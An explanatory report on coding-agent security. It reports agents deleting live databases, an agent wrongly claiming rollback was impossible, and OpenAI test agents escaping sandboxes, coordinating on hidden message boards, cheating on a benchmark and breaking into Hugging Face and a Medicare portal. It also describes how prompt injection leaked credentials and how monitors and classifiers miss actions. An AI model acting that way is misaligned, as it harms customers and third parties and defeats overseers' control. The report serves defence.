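The researcher Aonan Guan found another flaw, described in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. Claude Code's filter and the operating system could interpret the same address differently, so the filter could approve one site while the computer connected to another. According to Guan, the flaw had existed since the sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic says its own security team found it first and that Claude Code 2.1.88 fixed it on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report.

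Anthropic's web-fetching tool could visit certain trusted sites without asking the user, but its check could also accept an attacker's domain as trusted, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026). A misled agent might then have sent data to the attacker without the user's consent.

The longest dispute over a network boundary concerned AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter. AWS had advertised its Sandbox mode as providing "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, found that programs in this mode could still look up public domain names through DNS, and that these lookups could carry data out. The dates show how AWS's position changed:

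| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reported the problem |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS deployed a fix |
| 17 November 2025 | AWS said it had withdrawn the fix and was working on a stronger one |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS said it would change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust published its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS stopped programs in Sandbox mode from sending data out this way |

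AWS gave the problem a severity of 7.5 but said publicly that its services were "operating as expected". It said Sandbox mode allowed lookups so that programs could reach Amazon's file storage. That is a sensible reason for the design, but the lookups still broke the original promise of complete isolation. For customers who relied on that promise, the gap was a vulnerability until AWS fixed it or clearly warned them.

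The harm also depended on what the interpreter could read. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the default role in an AWS starter toolkit can include full access to a customer's stored secrets and read access to all of the account's file storage. This is a permissive default rather than a code flaw, but it would have made the DNS gap much more dangerous, and closing the gap does not reduce the role's permissions.

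AWS recommended a different mode, VPC mode, to customers who needed complete control over their traffic. Gębala reported in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that DNS lookups could still carry data out in that mode on 26 April 2026 unless the customer had added a DNS firewall. AWS says VPC mode takes more configuration, so this gap is best understood as a limitation that customers have to manage.

### Secret handling

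The security blog Embrace The Red reported to Cognition in April 2025 that prompt injection could lead Devin to leak secrets from its machine. Cognition acknowledged the report but did not answer questions about a fix, so the blog published its findings more than 120 days after reporting them, according to its post *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*.

The blog had recommended restricting internet access by default and giving customers detailed control over it. By August 2026, Cognition offered that control through security profiles, although it is unclear whether the disclosure prompted this. Devin still had open internet access when no profile applied. Adversa AI's *Devin Agent Security Risks* adds that Devin's cloud default requires no approval for individual actions, so a misled agent could use the secrets in its environment without asking anyone.

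Cursor's cloud agents also exposed secrets, but through a code flaw. In sessions with a browser, a malicious web page could connect without a login to a service on the agent's machine. An attacker could then run code in the session and get its files, credentials and GitHub tokens, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-61613* (2026). Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026 by requiring authentication.

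Customers of a hosted agent don't have to install such a fix, but they may still need to know about the flaw so they can replace exposed credentials. The public record did not appear until 15 July, so for three and a half months customers had no reason to check their tokens unless Cursor had told them privately.

*AI Coding Assistants' Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports related browser flaws in Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, which became public by early November. Malicious pages could steal credentials, read local files and cause agents to turn off their own safeguards. Developers who use an agent's browser to check a local website may not realize that it is another route for injected instructions.

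Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent inside a project's automated workflows, removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but its Read tool could still open a system file containing the workflow's Anthropic API key. Microsoft (2026) reported the flaw, and Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128. The sandbox in local Claude Code has the same gap between tools.

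Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that instructions hidden in a pull request title or comment could make three agents in GitHub workflows reveal credentials: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, Anthropic's product could post the leaked keys in a comment that anyone could read.

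GitHub's default would have limited this, because it withholds secrets from workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork (someone else's copy of the project). But most AI agents need secrets to work, so their workflows use a different trigger that supplies them, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. A team that follows an agent's setup instructions may give up a safe default without realizing it.

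Sometimes an agent can reach secrets even when the product has no flaw. *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) lists Cursor's full read access to the disk as a security issue, because the agent could read credential files. Cursor's documentation describes the same access as a setting. Since 1 October 2026, users have been able to make the agent ask before reading outside the project, but unrestricted reading is still the default.

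### What counts as a vulnerability?

Vendors can reasonably argue that not every bypass should be treated as a vulnerability, because a classifier will sometimes make mistakes and no update can prevent all of them. If Cursor had to publish a CVE each time Auto-review approved a bad command, customers would learn little beyond its existing warning that "Auto-review is not a security boundary". Honest warnings also let vendors offer partial protections, which are better than none.

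Customers can easily miss a warning on a documentation page, while words like "sandbox" and "allowlist" appear in the product itself. A fairer test is whether a customer who had read the vendor's description would have expected the product to block the access. AWS's Sandbox mode failed this test when AWS promised complete isolation. Cursor's broad read access passes because Cursor clearly documents what the agent can read, although the default may still be unwise.

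How a flaw is labeled also determines who finds out about it. Guan objects that Anthropic gave the address flaw no CVE and did not mention it in the release notes. The CVE for the earlier flaw named the sandbox runtime, a library that many Claude Code users have never heard of. Anthropic answers that it published a fix in the runtime's public code before Guan reported the address flaw. That shows Anthropic acted promptly, but few users read code changes to learn whether their sandbox had been working.

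Incomplete notices may also distort comparisons between products. In February 2026, Cohen and Fogel's comparison of coding agents listed no reported vulnerabilities for Claude Code, although GitLab's database already contained both the sandbox runtime flaw and the flaw in Claude Code's web-fetching tool. Someone choosing an agent from that table would have thought Claude Code's record was cleaner than it was.

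AWS has used the usual process for other AgentCore problems. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), an advisory published in July 2026, describes a flaw in the library that customers use to install packages in the Code Interpreter. An attacker had to be logged in and could run commands only inside the sandbox. The DNS gap arguably mattered more to a customer with private data, because it let information out. But after withdrawing its first fix for that gap, AWS chose to change the documentation instead, and it did not close the gap until April 2026.

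### Demonstrations or attacks?

A published flaw is evidence that an attack was possible, but not that anyone carried it out. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of that flaw on the day it became public. BeyondTrust demonstrated the AgentCore gap in an environment it had set up, with invented customer records and fake keys.

Other sources can make such demonstrations look like real thefts. OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents, classifies the AgentCore case as "a realized security breach". The monitor drew on news reports that attackers could extract personal data and credentials, but BeyondTrust's account identifies no customer who lost data or credentials. Anyone counting incidents from such a database should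 check whether each entry has a victim.

Microsoft started its research on Claude Code's GitHub Action after it observed prompt injection attempts in public repositories, so outsiders had at least begun trying the general technique. Those attempts don't show that anyone stole a key, but the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that no one did. Stolen data can leave through an approved site and look like ordinary traffic, and users who never learn that a boundary failed have little reason to search their logs.

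## What harm have coding agents done in practice?

Coding agents have deleted companies' data, interrupted an online service and broken into other organizations' computers. In the first three incidents in the table, an agent doing ordinary work caused damage using access already within its reach. In the other two, OpenAI's agents crossed boundaries while the company was training or testing them.

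| Incident | Who set the agent's access | Main damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The vendor, by default | Loss of a live database, until the customer restored it |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Amazon, through an engineer's role | A 13-hour interruption to one service |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | The customer and its hosting company, through a broad token | Loss of a live database and its recent backups, until the host restored them |
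| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, as evaluator | Intrusion into servers, with theft of credentials and private code |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, during training or testing | Unauthorized access to program files and non-public data |

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service that uses an agent to build apps. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build a web app. According to a press account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog post, Lemkin had been instructing the agent for nine days, and the app and its database were both on Replit. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction not to change anything.

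While working on the code, the agent could also change the production database that the live app used. It had this access by default because Replit did not yet automatically separate production data from development data. No technical control enforced the freeze, which depended on the model following written instructions, as did most of the rules that Yan found in CLAUDE.md files.

The agent deleted the database, which held executive contacts. It then told Lemkin that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved version) was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good.

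The agent had used only the access that Replit's product gave it, but Replit treated the deletion as a fault in the product. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. That weekend, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risking live code. Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

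### The AWS interruption involving Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and uses internally. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let it make changes to a system that customers use to track their spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

Amazon blamed the engineer's access, telling The Stack that Kiro by default requests authorization before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can use in a cloud account. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarizes the newspaper's report, adds that Amazon's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that nobody else had to review their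 changes. Amazon was both the vendor and the customer here, and the access came from its decisions as a customer.

Amazon said in a statement quoted by TechTarget that the interruption affected only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also said no customers contacted it about the interruption.

Amazon disputes that AI caused the AWS outage. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same interruption. Gizmodo replies that an agent made this mistake, even if a person could have made it too.

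Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose to delete and the role allowed it to. Amazon's account leaves unclear how the deletion got past the approval prompt. If Kiro asks for approval before every action by default, someone either approved the deletion or had configured Kiro not to ask. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which makes the second possibility more likely.

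Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, though The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer. The rule suggests that Amazon thought the problem went beyond one engineer's settings.

The Financial Times also reported an interruption involving another Amazon tool. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", according to Docker, which sells sandboxes and so benefits from stories about agents with too much access. The December interruption is better evidence because Amazon confirms it happened.

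### PocketOS and the Railway token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its data on Railway, a cloud hosting service. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task on 24 April 2026 in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes.

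A coding agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a Railway storage volume that contained the production database. According to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent had searched the project's code and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task.

Nobody had given the agent this token for the staging task. PocketOS had left it where the agent could read it, without realizing how much the token allowed, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says that Railway, the hosting company, neither limited the token to one environment nor asked for confirmation before deleting a volume. The agent's access thus resulted from both where PocketOS chose to keep the token and what Railway chose to let the token do.

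A Claude-powered coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, using a single request. PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old backup. Rental companies lost access to recent reservations and customer sign-ups that they needed for the weekend, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says that the crisis lasted 30 hours and that some customers cannot operate without the software.

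Railway later restored the missing data from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. It has also changed its API to prevent similar deletions, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds*, a summary of The Register's reporting.

Crane's account relies partly on what he calls a written confession by the agent. The Verge advises readers to treat such details with caution. A model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text, and may be as unreliable as the Replit agent's claim about rollback. The deletion and the recovery are better supported by evidence than the agent's reasons are.

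### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI ran the evaluation and set the agents' access. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) says it wanted to measure the models' maximum hacking ability, so it reduced their tendency to refuse and turned off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its public products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access and could install packages only through an internal service that fetched them from the internet. This setup resembles Snowflake's default for its cloud agents.

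The agents got past the network boundary by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they also turned the service into a message board. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but the board let them share discoveries and divide up the work.

Some agents then looked for answers to their test on other companies' systems. One took control of a sandbox where a Modal customer was running a related test. Others got into Hugging Face using login credentials already exposed online and additional unknown flaws. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

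The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents had already found the required answer by cheating. They kept going because they had read that the test also checked how an agent got its answer, but OpenAI's version did not. The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. A few agents recognized that the others were attacking real systems and refused to take part.

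The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained full control of at least one server and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Paubox reports that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or software packages.

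OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's own systems, reading 956 stored secrets and gaining administrator access to a research cluster. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026) describes two intrusions on 19 July, one of which began when agents escaped from the machine meant to contain them. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products.

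OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 4 July | Heavy use by the agents put the package service out of action |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service |
| By 8 July | The agents had rebuilt the message board and regained internet access |
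| 11 July | Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had found and contained an intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. OpenAI also was not monitoring models' reasoning during these evaluations, as it usually does. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

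Since then, OpenAI has isolated its research sandboxes more strictly and tightened their internet access. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they should pause the activity. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

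### The Australian Medicare portal

OpenAI found an earlier intrusion when it searched for similar cases. In June 2026, the company had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI controlled the agent's access, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a site that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got past the site's access controls and retrieved public and non-public data.

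The failed boundary was on the government's server, which should have allowed visitors only to request statistics. In an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, OpenAI said the agent had read some of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

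Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Part of the complaint was about delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August but did not tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Agency staff read the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

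According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the breach and its response. It said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

### What the OpenAI incidents can show about commercial products

The Hugging Face incident shows that highly capable agents can escape a sandbox that allows only package downloads. But it happened during an internal evaluation for which OpenAI had removed several safeguards that its customers normally get, so it does not show what Codex would do under commercial defaults when a customer asks it to fix a failing test.

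OpenAI later tested some of those safeguards. It found that using the instructions and surrounding software from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. OpenAI made this measurement itself, after the incident and on the same kind of task, so it is a weak guide to how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use.

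Containment is still relevant to vendors of coding agents and rented sandboxes, because they rely on similar boundaries. The problem also extends beyond OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. In a separate evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another laboratory's models, according to OpenAI. That evaluation used simulated networks, so it is evidence of how models behave, not of actual damage.

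### Legal consequences

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August 2026 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Alabama had already joined a coalition of states that wrote to OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face (Insurance Journal, *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). According to the Iowa Attorney General, the states said that OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" to residents of the coalition's states.

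California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the state's two main claims are that OpenAI created a public nuisance (conduct that endangers the public) by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and that it misled people about safety and security. California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct at issue.

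*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The warning signs in May partly support that claim, although OpenAI says the people who handled the July outage did not understand those signs. OpenAI also says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

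Australia's government plans to change the law and create an AI safety regulator, having accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident. The regulator could penalize companies that do not report security incidents quickly or do not allow independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by models they developed. It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any existing Australian law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

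These legal actions and proposals mainly concern what AI developers do with their own models. They do not settle who is responsible when a customer's coding agent uses a token the customer left in a file to delete a database.

### Why the record is incomplete

The public learns about only some incidents, and often by chance. Lemkin and Crane described their losses in public posts. Amazon responded publicly to the Kiro interruption only after employees spoke to a newspaper about it two months later. The engineer Vanlightly's blog mentions a man who was just trying out Gemini CLI when it deleted his files, a case known only because he reported it.

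Companies also have wide discretion over what to disclose. OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to communicate, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI appears to have found out and stopped them without telling the public. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* notes that there is no clear standard for when a company should report an agent that crosses a boundary without compromising a system.

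OpenAI has since disclosed more cases, and outside researchers have found others. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research laboratory Transluce found an unsuccessful attempt to hack a US Department of Education site, apparently by OpenAI's agents. Transluce could not clearly attribute some of the other activity it found. OpenAI's own disclosure that week concerned visits to public pages on government sites, with no evidence of a breach. OpenAI also warned that notifying an organization about an agent's behaviour does not necessarily mean that a security incident took place. A count of notifications would therefore overstate the number of intrusions.

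Late disclosure can also make a later incident look like the first. In August 2026, Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) described what it called Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. A man had asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class, and it removed a stranger from the list. The agent in the Medicare case had broken into a government site two months earlier, but Australians did not yet know about it.

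Incident databases also introduce errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry written partly by AI, says that the deletion led to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had recovered the data. A report in the AI Incident Database dates the PocketOS deletion to Friday, 25 April 2026, but that Friday was the 24th.

Near misses are even harder to count. When an approval prompt or a classifier stops a deletion, the user may just keep working, and the vendor has little reason to publish the event. Anthropic's description of Claude's blocked attempt to publish an internal report is an exception.

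People outside the vendors can't calculate how often coding agents cause damage because they don't know how many sessions end without harm. Vendors may not know either, because a customer might discover the damage later or never report it. Comparing vendors by incident counts is also misleading, because a popular product with outspoken customers will attract more reports than an equally risky product that few people use.

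## Would narrower defaults have prevented the harm, and what would they cost?

Narrower access would probably have prevented most of the published failures, including all three incidents in which an agent doing ordinary work deleted data or interrupted a service. How much it would hinder agents depends on what the vendor restricts. In the most detailed test so far, agents failed noticeably more often once they lost administrator rights. Also limiting their network access and protecting system files added few further failures.

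### Which limit would have stopped each case?

In the table, a verdict is "documented" if the vendor or whoever reported the problem named or adopted the remedy, and "inferred" if it rests only on the published facts.

| Case | Access used | Did the task need it? | Principle breached | What would have stopped or limited it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Writing to the live database | No | Least privilege | Narrower default | Documented |
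| AWS and Kiro | An engineer's broad role | Probably not | Least privilege | Narrower role | Documented |
| PocketOS | A token that could delete live data | No | Least privilege | Narrower token | Documented |
| Hugging Face | A package service linked to the internet | Yes | None clear | Stronger isolation | Documented |
| Medicare portal | Public websites | Yes | None clear | Neither | Inferred |
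| Cursor's command allowlist | Shell commands that skipped approval | No | Complete mediation | Stronger isolation | Inferred |
| Codex and Cursor folder flaws | Writing outside the project | No | Complete mediation | Stronger isolation | Inferred |
| Anthropic's sandbox runtime | Any site, despite an empty allowlist | No | Fail-safe defaults | Narrower default | Documented |
| AWS AgentCore | Lookups of any public domain | Only for Amazon's storage | Least privilege | Narrower default | Documented |
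| Devin's secrets | Stored secrets and any site | Not any site | Least privilege | Narrower default | Documented |
| Claude Code's GitHub Action | A system file that held a key | No | Complete mediation | Narrower default | Documented |
| PwnEscape | Network traffic from a microVM | Often | None clear | Stronger isolation | Inferred |
| Claude Code at startup | Commands stored in an untrusted project | No | Fail-safe defaults | Narrower default | Documented |
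| Phishing test at Anthropic | Cloud credentials and an outside server | No | Least privilege | Narrower default | Documented |
| Claude Cowork | Uploads to any Anthropic account | No | Least privilege | Narrower default | Documented |

The last three rows come from Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own security failures. Claude Code could run commands from a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the folder. It now waits for that agreement. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token.

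The phishing test shows why checking the agent's behaviour is not enough. A researcher persuaded an Anthropic employee to run a prompt that looked like a routine task but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes had no mismatch to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on network access and readable files would have worked.

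By this count, narrower access would have stopped ten of the fifteen cases. These are only the cases that became public, so that is not a general success rate. The ten also differ in who could have narrowed the access. At AWS and PocketOS, the role or token was too broad, and a tighter product default might not have helped. PocketOS's token was in the project's own code, so even an agent confined to the project folder could have read it. In three other cases (the sandbox runtime, the GitHub Action and Claude Code at startup), Anthropic had meant to impose a limit but its code left a gap. In the remaining five of the ten, the vendor's default was most clearly too loose.

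Stronger isolation would have helped in four cases. Anthropic reports that standard isolation software such as gVisor held up in its products, while its own custom-built proxy failed. That report predates PwnEscape, which showed that the host's kernel can fail too. The Medicare case is harder to prevent with either kind of limit, because an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit a public statistics site.

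### What do restrictions cost?

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much worse coding agents perform under enforced limits. They tested 12 models on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex and xAI's in Grok Build. The other four ran in a program called Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three levels:

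| Level | Network | Files | Privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Any site | No added limit | Administrator |
| Non-root | Any site | No added limit | Ordinary user |
| Strictest | 205 listed domains | Can read everything, but write only to the workspace and some temporary, cache and settings folders | Ordinary user who cannot gain more rights |

The researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, so the agents discovered them through ordinary error messages. The domain list was adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web and kept its wildcards for Amazon's and Google's clouds.

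| Model | Success, open | Success, non-root | Success, strictest | Extra cost, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 65.2% | 63.3% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 62.9% | 63.3% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
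| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 45.3% | 40.4% | 34% |

Every model performed worse and cost more under the strictest limits. The drop in performance ranged from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, whose costs rose the most, to 18.3 points for Claude Sonnet 5. With three attempts per task, small differences between models mean little.

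Part of the loss was unavoidable, because the strictest level made seven tasks impossible. Six required the agent to change a protected system folder. The network list alone blocked the seventh, which needed a file from a site not on the list.

On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost administrator rights, and to 65.1% under the strictest limits. Three quarters of the loss came from removing administrator rights, which vendors often leave in place on disposable machines. The remaining limits lowered success by another 1.8 points. This small drop is encouraging for network allowlists, but the researchers did not test the network limit separately, and their allowlist was broad, so one as short as Snowflake's might reduce success more.

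The agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. Most of the added failures were runs that ran out of time, and most of the rest ended with a wrong solution. To see where the extra money went, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest limits. The limits roughly tripled the median cost on both tasks. The agent still solved one task 84% of the time, but its success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%. In almost every restricted run, the agent was building a workaround, such as compiling tools it could not install in the usual way.

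Success fell mainly on tasks where the limits broke the benchmark's own reference solution, from 70.3% to 54.5%. On tasks where the reference solution still worked, it barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Fixing a test after a setup script has installed everything the agent needs is probably closer to the second group.

Some of the drawbacks of narrower defaults may also be avoidable. Agents that hit the network limit had an average of 10.5 requests refused, often because they or their package installers kept trying the same site. A product could tell the agent its limits at the start, as Devin does with its allowlist. The study measured only the drawbacks of the limits, so it cannot show how many attacks they would stop.

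### Approval prompts and fatigue

Approval prompts take up users' time but often fail to stop dangerous commands. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Code users approved about 93% of prompts, slightly below the 97% it reported in August. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, consistent with fatigue. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to support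 its switch to auto mode.

A sandbox can reduce permission prompts while keeping firm limits on the agent. Anthropic reports that its shell sandbox cut these prompts by 84% in internal use. Commands inside the sandbox could mostly run without approval, so in this case narrower access made the agent less tiresome to use. The figure does not show whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

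Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Auto mode, which uses a classifier to decide which actions to block, needs less configuration but makes mistakes. In tests described there, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on important infrastructure.

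### The case for permissive defaults

The strongest argument for permissive defaults is that restrictions can get in users' way. An agent that cannot install packages can fail at the first task a customer gives it, and users cannot leave an agent to work alone if it asks before every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that asking every time was a safe default but kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

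Many users switch off strict permission defaults altogether. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Before OpenAI introduced its automated reviewer, Codex users had to choose between frequent approval requests and Full Access, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). A looser default may protect users better than a strict one if they are more likely to leave it on.

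The argument against a strict network limit is even stronger for a disposable machine that holds a copy of a public project and no secrets. An attacker who takes control of the agent gets only code that anyone can download, and the vendor deletes the machine afterwards. The limit would make some tasks fail and protect almost nothing.

That reasoning is sound for a student who tries an agent on an open-source project. A company usually runs the agent on a private repository, which is worth stealing even if the machine holds no passwords, and the agent needs some credential to push its work. A disposable machine also doesn't protect other people's systems. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that an agent tried and failed to carry out a supply-chain attack on an open-source software project during a government-backed assessment in July 2026.

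The evidence that users switch protections off also comes mostly from approval prompts, which interrupt them many times a day. A network allowlist interrupts them only when the agent needs a site that is not on it. The complaints about Codex cloud's offline phase show that blocked network access can frustrate users too, but not that most customers respond by giving the agent access to the whole internet.

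### Narrowing the network and credentials separately

On a disposable machine, a vendor can let the agent run any command as administrator while limiting which sites the agent can reach and which credentials it can use. This avoids the restriction that had the greatest drawbacks in Davidovich and colleagues' test, and keeps the limits that matter most for preventing data theft and database deletion.

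Narrow credentials can prevent harm even when the agent has misunderstood its instructions. Anthropic's internal incident log, described in its account of auto mode, includes cases in which Claude deleted branches on a remote server, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. A credential limited to one branch would have prevented the deletions, and one limited to a test database would have blocked the attempt to change the production database. A credential broker could have prevented Claude from accessing the token.

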